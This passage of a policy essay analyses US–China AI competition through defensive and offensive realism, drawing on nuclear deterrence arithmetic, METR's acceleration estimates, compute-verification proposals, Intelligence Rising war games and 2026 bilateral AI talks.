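A disarming strike, the first row of the table, is the hardest to achieve. An attacker would have to hit submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at the same time. AI could help by combining data from many sensors, but Edward Geist argues in his 2023 book on AI and nuclear war that no computer could do this well enough if the defender used decoys and deception. Fearon follows Geist and adds that nobody can rehearse such a strike, so nobody could reliably estimate its chance of success.

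Destroying every weapon in an arsenal is difficult even when each attempt is very likely to succeed. Suppose a country has 100 weapons and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Even at 99.9 percent per weapon, there is about a 10 percent chance that at least one survives. In practice the attempts would not be independent. A breakthrough that worked against many weapons at once could make complete success more likely, and a software error shared across the attempts could make the whole attack fail.

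Missile defense has to cope with missiles that change course unpredictably and with cheap decoys. A state that lost confidence in its missiles could also deliver bombs by other means. Fearon notes that Russia seems to have developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defense. He expects most damage from hacking command systems to be temporary, and thinks states can protect these systems by isolating them more strictly and using printed codes. He makes an exception for an AI that could control the minds of leaders and officers, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be the main problem in that case.

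Fearon mostly considers these threats separately, but a combination would be worse, especially for China, which has a smaller arsenal. If a strike destroyed 95 percent of 300 warheads and defenses stopped 80 percent of the rest, three would get through, compared with 30 from an arsenal of 3,000. Chinese planners would have reason to worry about this, although three might well be enough to deter an attack, given that North Korea has kept itself safe from invasion with a small arsenal and a population 7 percent the size of America's.

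States would respond, and the response might itself be dangerous. They could hide nuclear weapons in a rival's cities or on the seabed, or program missiles that need no contact after launch. Fearon thinks a calmly planned first strike is unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack, and a partial improvement in first-strike capability would make that fear worse.

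This kind of analysis shows what a disarming attack would require and how a defender could frustrate it, but not how well either country's secret programs work or what a superintelligence could invent. On superintelligence, Fearon argues that if we assume an AI can do anything the laws of physics allow, no policy offers protection and there is nothing left to discuss. That is a fair point about method, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

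### The lead and the pace

A deterrent that survives gradual improvements could still fail if a rival's capabilities jumped too quickly for countermeasures. Katzke and Futerman take the assumption of such a jump from advocates of racing, and the evidence for it is indirect.

Estimates of the American lead in AI vary with the test and the month. In July 2026, ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported an estimate by the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that the performance gap had shrunk to 6 percent in June, from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at about 3 percent.

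At the end of October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis revised its index, adding real software engineering, scientific tasks and more unpublished questions. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先* ("Why are American models ahead again?"), reported that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ranked twelfth on the new version with 47 points, 28 percent below the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 65. A Kimi model had ranked fourth on the old version. The new test may be the better guide, since it gives more weight to long, difficult work than to answering questions. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months.

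These rankings show that many developers are close behind the leaders, but they compare released products, so they are weak evidence about military power or unreleased models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese ones. With so many competitors, a lasting monopoly on any given capability is unlikely, though a short one is possible.

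The best evidence on pace comes from METR, an independent evaluator whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

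How much a doubling of pace would widen the lead depends on how analysts measure it. Suppose China starts nine months behind and keeps to the old pace while an American company moves twice as fast. After a year, the company is 21 months ahead, measured in progress at the old pace, and China would need another 21 months to reach the level the company has by then. But if analysts measure the lag as the time since the company was at China's current level, it will have grown only from nine months to ten and a half, because the company covered that ground in half the time.

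A steady doubling would therefore widen a lead without producing a sudden leap, which would require the pace itself to keep rising as each model helped build a better one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This finding makes the premise of a sudden leap more credible than it was when Katzke and Futerman wrote in 2024. It also weakens Vaynman and Volpe's 2025 assumption that the major powers would reach important milestones at nearly the same time.

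But progress on well-specified tasks does not by itself bring military dominance. Fearon points out that even a brilliant weapon design needs factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions by people who disagree. All of this takes time, which would give a rival a chance to respond or attack. The delay would be shortest for software, which is one reason to worry more about cyberattacks than about new missile shields.

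### Telling a superintelligence project from a product

Rivals could agree not to attempt a leap if each could see whether the other was complying. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman explained in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) why such monitoring is difficult. As Katzke and Futerman summarize it, inspectors must see enough to confirm compliance, but not so much that they endanger the state they are inspecting. For example, inspecting an army for one weapon may also reveal its other weapons.

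An agreement is possible only if inspectors need no more access than the inspected state can safely allow. How much access they need depends partly on the trust threshold discussed earlier, since a state that would be ruined by a rival's cheating needs to see more.

The two tests in Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) affect opposite sides of this inequality. If military and civilian uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors must look more closely, which raises n. If the technology is integrated throughout the armed forces and the economy, inspectors will come across other secrets, which lowers m. Nuclear power does well on both tests, because a visit to a reactor reveals little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Inspecting a general-purpose AI model, by contrast, could expose algorithms and training data that companies and armies want to protect.

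Katzke and Futerman argue that an ASI project is an exception because its data centers are large and nobody yet relies on its product. They concede in a footnote that such a project might become harder to recognize if developers learned to spread training across many sites or use much less computing power.

The point about size is stronger than the point about reliance. Very large data centers are hard to hide, but the leading developers sell their models to the public, so a training run that might produce superintelligence would look from outside like training for next year's product. The run would also already be integrated with the commercial business, since the models that help with research at Anthropic are part of that business. An agreement could instead limit the size of all training runs, whatever their purpose. Inspectors could check a size limit more easily than a limit based on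 purpose, but both countries would have to give up some commercial progress.

Governments could also make military systems easier to distinguish from civilian ones. In the 1960s, American and Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used similar launch sites. By the 1970s the armed forces had put their missiles in hardened silos, while the space agencies kept liquid-fueled rockets above ground. Nobody had designed this difference for arms control, but it helped outsiders tell the two apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest giving military AI separate hardware and digital markers. These would help identify weapons, but not a commercial model that was about to become superintelligent.

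### What inspectors could check

Satellite images can show a large data center being built, and records of power use and chip sales help estimate its capacity, but none of this shows what the chips are doing. Miles Brundage, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that outside signals alone could distinguish civilian from military computing, or authorized from unauthorized. He proposes instead to account for how a country uses its chips and reduce the unexplained part, which he calls "dark compute," to a tolerable amount.

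As algorithms improve, inspectors have to account for a larger share of a country's chips to prevent a forbidden training run. In a hypothetical example, a run requires 10²⁷ calculations and each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second, so 100,000 chips would finish it in about 116 days. If the country had two million such chips, inspectors who accounted for 95 percent of them would leave just enough for the run. If better algorithms cut the required calculations to a tenth, inspectors would have to account for more than 99.5 percent of the chips to prevent a run from finishing in the same time.

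Hardware could reveal more about what chips are doing while exposing fewer secrets. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on the subject, describe a proposed security processor that would sit beside each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It could confirm that the chip had followed agreed rules, ideally without showing inspectors the model or its data. In the terms used above, it would lower n without increasing the inspected state's exposure.

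Both countries would first have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that if the countries couldn't agree on one design, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the processors gave different results. The countries would still need an enclosure that both trusted, and physical defenses are harder to verify than software.

Inspectors would also watch the factories and examine a sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If examination always exposes tampering, the chance of catching at least one of k altered devices is 1 − 0.999ᵏ. That is 0.1 percent for a single altered device, 63 percent for a thousand, and over 99 percent for five thousand. Sampling could therefore catch cheating on the scale needed to train a large model, but it would be nearly useless against theft of a finished model, for which Aarne and Petrie say one compromised device may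 be enough.

Chips without the processor are another gap. Governments would have to register existing stocks and look for secret factories, probably with help from their intelligence agencies. Small numbers of chips would still go undetected, which matters less for training the largest models than for running stolen ones. Proposals like this show that a system could work in principle, but not that two governments that distrust each other would build it in time. Brundage notes that earlier verification agreements took years of research and negotiation.

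Sorted by Jervis's two variables, the domains look like this:

| Domain | Balance | Distinguishability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer networks | No single answer; whoever finds flaws first may have a temporary advantage | Low | Low on the balance, fairly high on distinguishability |
| Conventional forces | Probably defense on land; surprise missile attacks may favor offense | Moderate, and likely to fall | Low |
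| Nuclear forces | Retaliation probably survives, under more strain for small arsenals | Moderate: weapons and sensors are partly visible, software is not | Moderate |
| Superintelligence | Unknown; offense if a sudden leap is possible | High for the size of a project, low for its purpose | Very low on the balance, moderate on distinguishability |

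## Evidence from war games and from US–China dealings

Nobody has seen two states race to build superintelligence, so the closest evidence comes from war games that simulate such a race and from how the US and China already deal with each other over AI.

### Simulated races

The largest set of games comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about the race to advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) drew lessons from 43 games. Three of them ran the games between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours of play. Two teams played governments, normally the United States and China, and two played technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. Each turn represented about two years. In a turn, a team could take two policy actions, described in its own words, and decide which technologies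 to research. Teams had to commit to their choices before seeing what the others had done, and could keep those choices secret. The facilitator then resolved all the moves together. The most advanced technology in the game was "radically transformative AI," which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that built it had to roll dice to find out whether it was safe.

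In "quite a few games," the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching the most advanced AI. For example, a Chinese government team that learned how close Alphabet was might join Tencent in a cyber operation to halt the research or steal it. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan and seize its chip factories. In a few games, players used nuclear weapons. The facilitators became more worried about war after running the games. They think a government that is behind will feel justified in attacking if no treaty guarantees its independence afterwards, which is close to what Katzke and Futerman predicted from theory. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, so a monopoly was far from certain, but teams still attacked because they feared one.

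Agreements to slow AI development or pursue it jointly were rare. When teams made one, the facilitator could privately ask each team whether it was complying or cheating. More work on verification made cheating harder, but usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated anyway. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, though the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. At least 39 of the games included some players who worked on AI or AI policy or were training to, which suggests that understanding the danger is not enough to produce restraint.

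Other results are more encouraging for defensive realists. As Jervis would have expected, building up conventional military power was less destabilizing than building up cyber power, perhaps because it was visible, whereas teams could prepare cyberattacks in secret. Talks that began in the last turn usually failed, while the best outcomes followed years of trust-building and a treaty with strong verification. The facilitators also came to think that rival governments had to guarantee each other's survival, much as Patell and Guest recommend, but they had no good answer to what would stop the winner from breaking its word. American elections made promises even less reliable, especially when a Republican president succeeded a Democrat, though the size of the effect depended on how players portrayed the new president.

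### What the games can't show

Some of these results come from the game's rules, which will produce races whoever plays. Accumulating power was one way to win, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum. They also designed it so that companies would get ahead of any government that didn't act early.

The same people designed the game, ran it and wrote up the results, and they filled in their standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They mostly describe frequency in words, which vary too much for anyone to work out a rate. Their summary says that races "often" end with the loser using force, while their detailed results say this happened in "quite a few games". Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) says that governments "sometimes" resort to force.

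None of the games took place in China. Twenty-one were in Britain, seven in the United States, seven in other countries and eight entirely online. The facilitators report that the team playing China was usually more consistent than the team playing the United States and at least as careful about safety. Their report is mostly evidence of how people in Europe and America imagine Chinese leaders.

A proposal published by War on the Rocks calls for war games that work like experiments, with controlled variables and enough repetitions to test a hypothesis statistically. Intelligence Rising was mainly a teaching exercise. A proper test of defensive realism would change one condition at a time and count how often teams attacked. The condition could be whether teams could see each other's research, or whether they could survive a rival's breakthrough.

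RAND's exercise is smaller but gives a closer view of how officials might reason. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports six runs of a scenario in which participants advised the US president. They first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had reached what it regarded as AGI and asked for government support.

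The advice depended heavily on what participants believed about the technology. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if that meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an entente with China. Van Evera made a similar argument about the leaders of 1914. But the organizers didn't assign participants their beliefs, so some may already have been hawks and then adopted a theory that supported their views. And since everyone was advising Washington, the runs can't show how Beijing would have interpreted the advice.

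Swaine (2026), in *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, describes a closed-door Sino-American crisis simulation that he helped organize. The American team thought it was signaling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. This is only one simulation, but it illustrates a weakness in Glaser's advice about costly signals, which is that even a sincere one can fail if the other side misreads it.

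### What the two governments have agreed

Chinese state broadcaster CCTV's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* ("A US–China AI 'Turning Point'?", 2026) traces the official talks to a 2023 summit in San Francisco. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI's risks and how to govern it. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. In May 2026, during Donald Trump's visit to China, the two governments decided to hold talks on AI again.

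*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York in September, American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. After Xi's visit to the White House later that month, the US government announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," with the next exchange due by November. The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, so the dialogue is not specifically about ASI. The Chinese statement that Lonergan quotes stressed preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control. CCTV later reported that both sides had agreed to the channel, and Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society told CCTV that he understood it was already running.

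The same program gave an example of how such a channel might be used. In September, CNN reported that an American military intelligence analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. US forces had begun preparing to board the ship when an officer looked at the report again and discovered that AI had helped to write it. Chinese state television had an obvious interest in repeating the story, but the incident shows that human control is useful, because an officer caught the mistake, and that it may not be enough, because other people had nearly acted on it.

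Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying "any" military decisions, while Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, describes an agreement about major ones. The difference matters because governments can easily keep a person involved in a nuclear launch, but requiring one for every military decision would rule out many autonomous weapons and some defenses against fast missiles. Udinmwen adds that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

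The Chinese account is narrower. Xinhua (2026), in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), reported that Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control at all times. It did not mention military decisions. It said Trump proposed cooperation on "super intelligence," in a sentence that also covered farm products and energy. Bessent may have described a real exchange that Beijing chose not to publicize, but until Beijing confirms it, the Lima statement on nuclear weapons is stronger evidence than the Shenzhen one.

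Xinhua also reported that the leaders would draw up an action plan for a relationship of "constructive strategic stability." Arms controllers should not read too much into the phrase, because Xi's remarks apply it to the whole relationship, including trade, illegal drugs, migration and telephone fraud. In the 1990 US–Soviet statement, strategic stability had the narrower meaning of removing the incentives to strike first.

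### Competition alongside the talks

None of this has slowed the competition. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins" and China's latest five-year plan as calling on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. According to CCTV, US defense secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy for "AI-first" forces early in 2026 and promised to win the race. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) described Trump resisting curbs on AI at the September summit while Xi urged safeguards, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported much the same split on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

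The two governments are also trying to keep technology from each other. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in November 2026 tightened limits on chips and on remote access to them. In September, US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China proposed export controls on some of its own AI technology in October.

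Distillation shows how hard it is to judge intentions in AI. A company might do it to sell a cheaper chatbot, but the result would also help a government that wanted military parity, and an American intelligence agency looking at the traffic might not be able to tell which purpose it served. Chip limits make Washington's intentions similarly hard for Beijing to judge. They are meant to hold back Chinese weapons, but the same chips run hospitals and factories, so Beijing can reasonably conclude that Washington wants to hold back the whole economy, as offensive realists recommended.

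Most of this conduct fits either school of realism:

| Conduct | If fear is the main motive | If ambition is the main motive |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for AI incidents | Each side wants to avoid a war that neither intends | Each side wants to avoid an accident while it tries to win |
| Human control of nuclear use | Both want deterrence to be safe from machine error | Neither gives up anything it was planning to do |
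| American chip limits | The United States wants enough of a margin to survive a surprise | It wants to keep China weaker |
| China's calls for safeguards | Its leaders fear losing control of AI | Limits would cost the leading country more |
| "AI-first" forces and "commanding heights" | Each side arms because it can't tell what the other is building | Each side wants to dominate |

Offensive realism does explain the record more simply. It predicts that great powers will compete hard and cooperate when they have to give up little, which fairly describes 2026. Defensive realists can explain the same record, but they have to add that the technology is hard to observe and may favor the attacker, the conditions under which Jervis expected even frightened states to behave badly. The record therefore doesn't refute defensive realism, but it gives it little support. Stronger support would be a limit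 that required one of the governments to give up something it wanted, such as an agreement to allow Chinese inspectors in the largest American data centers in return for American inspectors in Chinese ones. No agreement so far requires anything like that.

### What a hotline can reveal

Lonergan argues that the September agreements are confidence-building measures, voluntary and non-binding steps that reduce secrecy and the risk of misreading. They are not arms control, because they don't restrain either country's AI development, change the balance between the two, or include verification or enforcement. This seems right, and it is fairer to judge the agreements by whether they reduce secrecy and the risk of misreading. The Moscow–Washington hotline, which opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, didn't remove any missiles, but its purpose was to let leaders exchange messages quickly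 when a misunderstanding could be fatal.

Lonergan finds enough shared interest for something similar. In a 2021 position paper, the Chinese government warned that military AI could deepen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Washington has similar worries, especially about AI in decisions on nuclear weapons. Two rivals can share such worries whatever they think of each other's intentions, because an accidental war would serve neither.

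A defensive realist might hope for more, since Glaser argued that a state can reveal its motives through actions that a greedy state would avoid. Whether a hotline does this depends on how differently the two kinds of state would behave. Let p be the probability, before the action, that the rival is a security seeker. Let a be the chance that a security seeker would take the action, and b the chance that a greedy state would. Once the rival has acted, the probability that it is a security seeker is

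pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose p is 50 percent. Agreeing to open a channel requires little commitment, so a might be 95 percent and b 80 percent, and the estimate rises only to 54 percent. Now suppose the rival uses the channel to report a serious failure in a secret military system. A state planning a surprise would be very reluctant to do that, so b might be only 10 percent. If a is 60 percent, the estimate rises from 50 to 86 percent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how using the channel honestly could reveal far more about the rival than agreeing to open it.

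The most revealing reports, however, would be the hardest for a frightened government to make, because they expose its weaknesses. Perhaps the two governments could begin by reporting accidents in civilian systems and move on to military ones if neither abused the information. This would follow Jervis's advice to divide a large bargain into small ones.

### What does each side want?

Defensive realism recommends restraint towards a rival that mainly wants security, so its advice on China depends on whether China is such a rival. Xi's repeated calls to keep AI under human control are weak evidence that it is, because a country that is behind has good reason to support rules that would slow the leader, whatever its intentions. The call for "commanding heights" is also weak evidence of the opposite, since a state that feared for its security would want them too.

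Taiwan is the harder case. According to Xinhua, Xi told Trump at Shenzhen that the United States must do the right thing on Taiwan to avoid serious upsets in the relationship. Beijing regards the island as Chinese territory and so would not see taking control as expansion, but most people in Taiwan, and the countries that might defend it, would see an invasion as conquest. A government can hold this aim without wanting to dominate the world, but American reassurance about AI would do nothing to satisfy it and might even make an attack look safer. On this issue China fits Glaser's description of a state with mixed motives, so Washington has to deter and reassure it at the same time.

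Lonergan points out that Chinese leaders also judge AI by whether it threatens the regime and the party, which is not quite the same as national security. This supports the case for restraint, because a party that wants to control everything at home has its own reasons to fear an AI it can't control. But it also makes reassurance harder. If party leaders believe that American AI could weaken their hold on the public, a promise not to attack China's nuclear forces would not address that fear, and they might see a threat to their survival in a product that American officials regard as an ordinary export.

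Washington looks no better by the same test. A Chinese analyst who set aside American assurances would see a president who says that whoever wins AI wins, a defense secretary who promises to win the race, a widening set of chip controls, and resistance to international limits. An American official would answer that a lead deters war and leaves room for caution. That may be sincere, but the analyst can't check it, and American officials give China little credit for similar explanations. Some American conduct is more reassuring. Washington proposed the incident channel, and Bessent defended it as a move towards transparency between the two leading AI powers. Xinhua also reported Trump as saying that the United States does not support Taiwan's independence. A security seeker might give that kind of assurance, though a later president could withdraw it.

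Much of what each government says about limits may reflect its place in the race. The leader resists them and the follower asks for them, and both would probably change their positions if China pulled ahead. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) divides the pursuit of AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is about to reach it, one has it and the other doesn't, and both have it. It expects constant tension between rivalry and the need for some coordination, and warns that the phases may be hard to tell apart if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved. All the conduct described here comes from the first phase. A government that is willing to talk now might behave very differently if it thought its rival was a few months from AGI.
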